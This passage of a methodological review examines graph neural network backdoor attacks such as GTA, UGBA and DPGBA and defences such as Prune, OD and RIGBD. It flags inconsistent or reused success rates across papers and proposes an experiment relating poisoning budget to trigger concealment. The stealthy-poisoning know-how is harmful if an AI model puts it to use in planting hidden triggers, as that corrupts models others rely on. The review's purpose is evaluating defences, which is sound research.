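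Some success rates differ even within one paper. Dai and colleagues report a success rate of 75.5% for SBA-Samp with 2,400 poisoned nodes in their budget test but 61.0% in their pruning test, though they describe the settings as the same. The rate for SBA-Gen is also lower in the pruning test, at 70.8% compared with 85.9%, while the rate for GTA is 94.8% in both. They probably reran SBA but not GTA.

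Both versions of SBA fell by about 15 points, which looks more like an unreported change of setting than chance, although SBA's results can vary a good deal between runs because it draws its trigger and poisoned nodes at random. Without the code for each run, there is no way to tell which figure is right. The conclusion about pruning holds either way, but estimates of how much budget a learned trigger saves depend on the figure used. If SBA-Samp's success rate with 2,400 nodes is 75.5%, GTA needs about 520 nodes to match it; if the rate is 61.0%, GTA would need only about 230.

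Zhang and colleagues likewise give two success rates for DPGBA with 40 poisoned nodes on Cora, 97.72% in their main results and 93.48% in their budget test. They used fewer rounds of link deletion in the budget test, but that affects only the defence. The gap is about 11 of the roughly 270 target nodes, so different random splits could explain much of it.

### Figures that match too closely

Zhang and Dai probably reused some of the results for GTA from the earlier paper by Dai and colleagues, although the budgets differ. On Flickr, Dai and colleagues report success rates of 99.9%, 99.7% and 66.2% on the three architectures, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 34.9 points. Zhang and Dai report the same six numbers with twice the budget, 160 nodes instead of 80. GTA's result against GAT on OGB-arxiv, 94.3% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, is also the same with 160 nodes and with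 565. Two runs of a random experiment seldom agree to the last decimal, even with the same budget.

The RIGBD paper also seems to reuse earlier results for pruning. Its success rates and accuracies for GTA and UGBA under Prune on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, twelve numbers in all, match those of Dai and colleagues to two decimal places. Dai and colleagues averaged their results over three architectures, with 10, 40 and 160 poisoned nodes respectively. The RIGBD paper lists them alongside results for an undefended GCN with 40, 160 and 565 poisoned nodes. The difference between the two rows therefore reflects changes in budget and victim model as well as the effect of pruning.

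Dai and colleagues report suspiciously low Pubmed averages for GTA and UGBA. In their first experiment, Zhang and Dai repeat these averages, rounded, as results for a GCN.

None of this overturns the main findings, since GTA fails against pruning and UGBA survives it by a wide margin. But differences of a few points between these papers can't support a claim about budget or concealment.

Larger differences can come from running different versions of an attack under one name, as probably happened with DPGBA under Prune.

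### Fixed thresholds and familiar graphs

Testing a defence at one threshold doesn't show how it performs at others. A defender who prunes 10% of links could instead prune 5% and lose less accuracy on clean data, or 20% and lose more. On OGB-arxiv, a stricter threshold would probably remove many more of UGBA's triggers, but Dai and colleagues didn't try one.

Even the effect of the 10% cut on accuracy is unclear. With a GCN on an unpoisoned OGB-arxiv graph, Dai and colleagues found that pruning lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 62.1%. Zhang and Dai, who also removed about 10% of links, report 66.2% before pruning and 66.3% after. A defender relying on the second result could justify a much stricter threshold than one relying on the first.

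The same percentage also gives a much lower similarity threshold on Cora than on OGB-arxiv, so surviving Prune on Cora is weaker evidence of concealment.

OD usually removes 3% of nodes. If the attacker poisons 40 nodes on Cora, that would remove at most about 69 of the 120 trigger nodes. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that OD lowered UGBA's success rate to 0.03%. OD may have removed mainly the 40 nodes that connected triggers to their targets, which would be enough to disconnect every trigger. Zhang and colleagues don't report the share of nodes they removed, so it may also have been more than 3%.

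Most of the benchmark graphs are homophilic, which suits defences that look for dissimilar neighbours. Zhang and colleagues class Flickr as heterophilic, but by Pan and colleagues' feature-based measure, clean nodes resemble their neighbours more on Flickr (0.32) than on Pubmed (0.26) or Cora (0.18). Papers that group graphs by homophily therefore need to specify whether they mean label or feature homophily.

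Little can be learned about budgets from the clearly heterophilic graphs on which Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD, because the graphs are so small that 20 poisoned nodes made up about a tenth of each one. Each run also had only about 20 targets, so one more success would raise the success rate by about five percentage points.

Papers also tend to test a new attack against defences its designers know about, and a new defence against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Some attacks aren't even tested against all the existing defences. CGBA, for instance, was tested against Prune but not the newer OD. Success in either kind of test shows that a new method works against earlier ones, which is weaker than robustness against an opponent who can adapt.

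### An experiment that could trace the trade-off

Existing experiments vary budget and concealment separately, as Dai and colleagues did for UGBA and Zhang and Dai did for DPGBA. Both teams also retuned the attack's settings for each budget, so the weight on concealment may have changed along with the number of poisoned nodes without the papers reporting it.

Zhang and colleagues varied the budget with and without RIGBD but didn't vary concealment. Pan and colleagues (2026) reran the older attacks in their own set-up. Their results are useful as a partial replication, but they add another set of figures and don't make the old ones comparable.

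A fair comparison would have to vary budget, concealment and defence together and keep everything else fixed:

1. The researchers use one data split, one set of labelled nodes, one trigger size, one rule for choosing poisoned nodes and the same network sizes throughout. They run every attack again instead of copying earlier results.
2. They set the budget at, say, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of the labelled nodes. On OGB-arxiv, with 10% of all nodes labelled, that is 17, 51, 169, 508 and 1,693 poisoned nodes.
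3. At each budget, they train one attack at four levels of concealment. DPGBA with UGBA's similarity loss would be suitable, because its weights can be raised gradually. They retune the strengthening loss at each level, since Zhang and Dai found that it has to rise with the weight on concealment.
4. They measure concealment with detectors that the attacker didn't train against, separately for training and test triggers.
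5. They apply Prune, OD, RIGBD and CoGBD to the same triggers. Each defence gets the strictest threshold that costs no more than one point of accuracy on a clean graph.
6. They count success only on targets from outside the target class, and attach the same triggers to a model trained on clean data, because some triggers work without any poisoning.

The main result would be the smallest budget that reaches, for example, 90% success at each level of concealment. If an attack needed 100 poisoned nodes with conspicuous triggers and 300 with well-hidden ones, hiding the triggers would require 200 more poisoned nodes, or 600 more injected nodes at three per trigger. If 100 were still enough, concealment would require no extra poisoned nodes on that graph. Repeating the experiment with UGBA's clustering, which selects the nodes to poison, would show how much of any increase better selection could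 avoid.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Five budgets, four levels of concealment and five repetitions make 100 sets of triggers. DPGBA trains in about a minute on OGB-arxiv, and at that rate all 100 sets would take less than two hours. Testing each set on three architectures, with no defence and with each of the four defences, would mean training 1,500 victim models. Tuning would add to the total, as would training attacks tailored to each defence.
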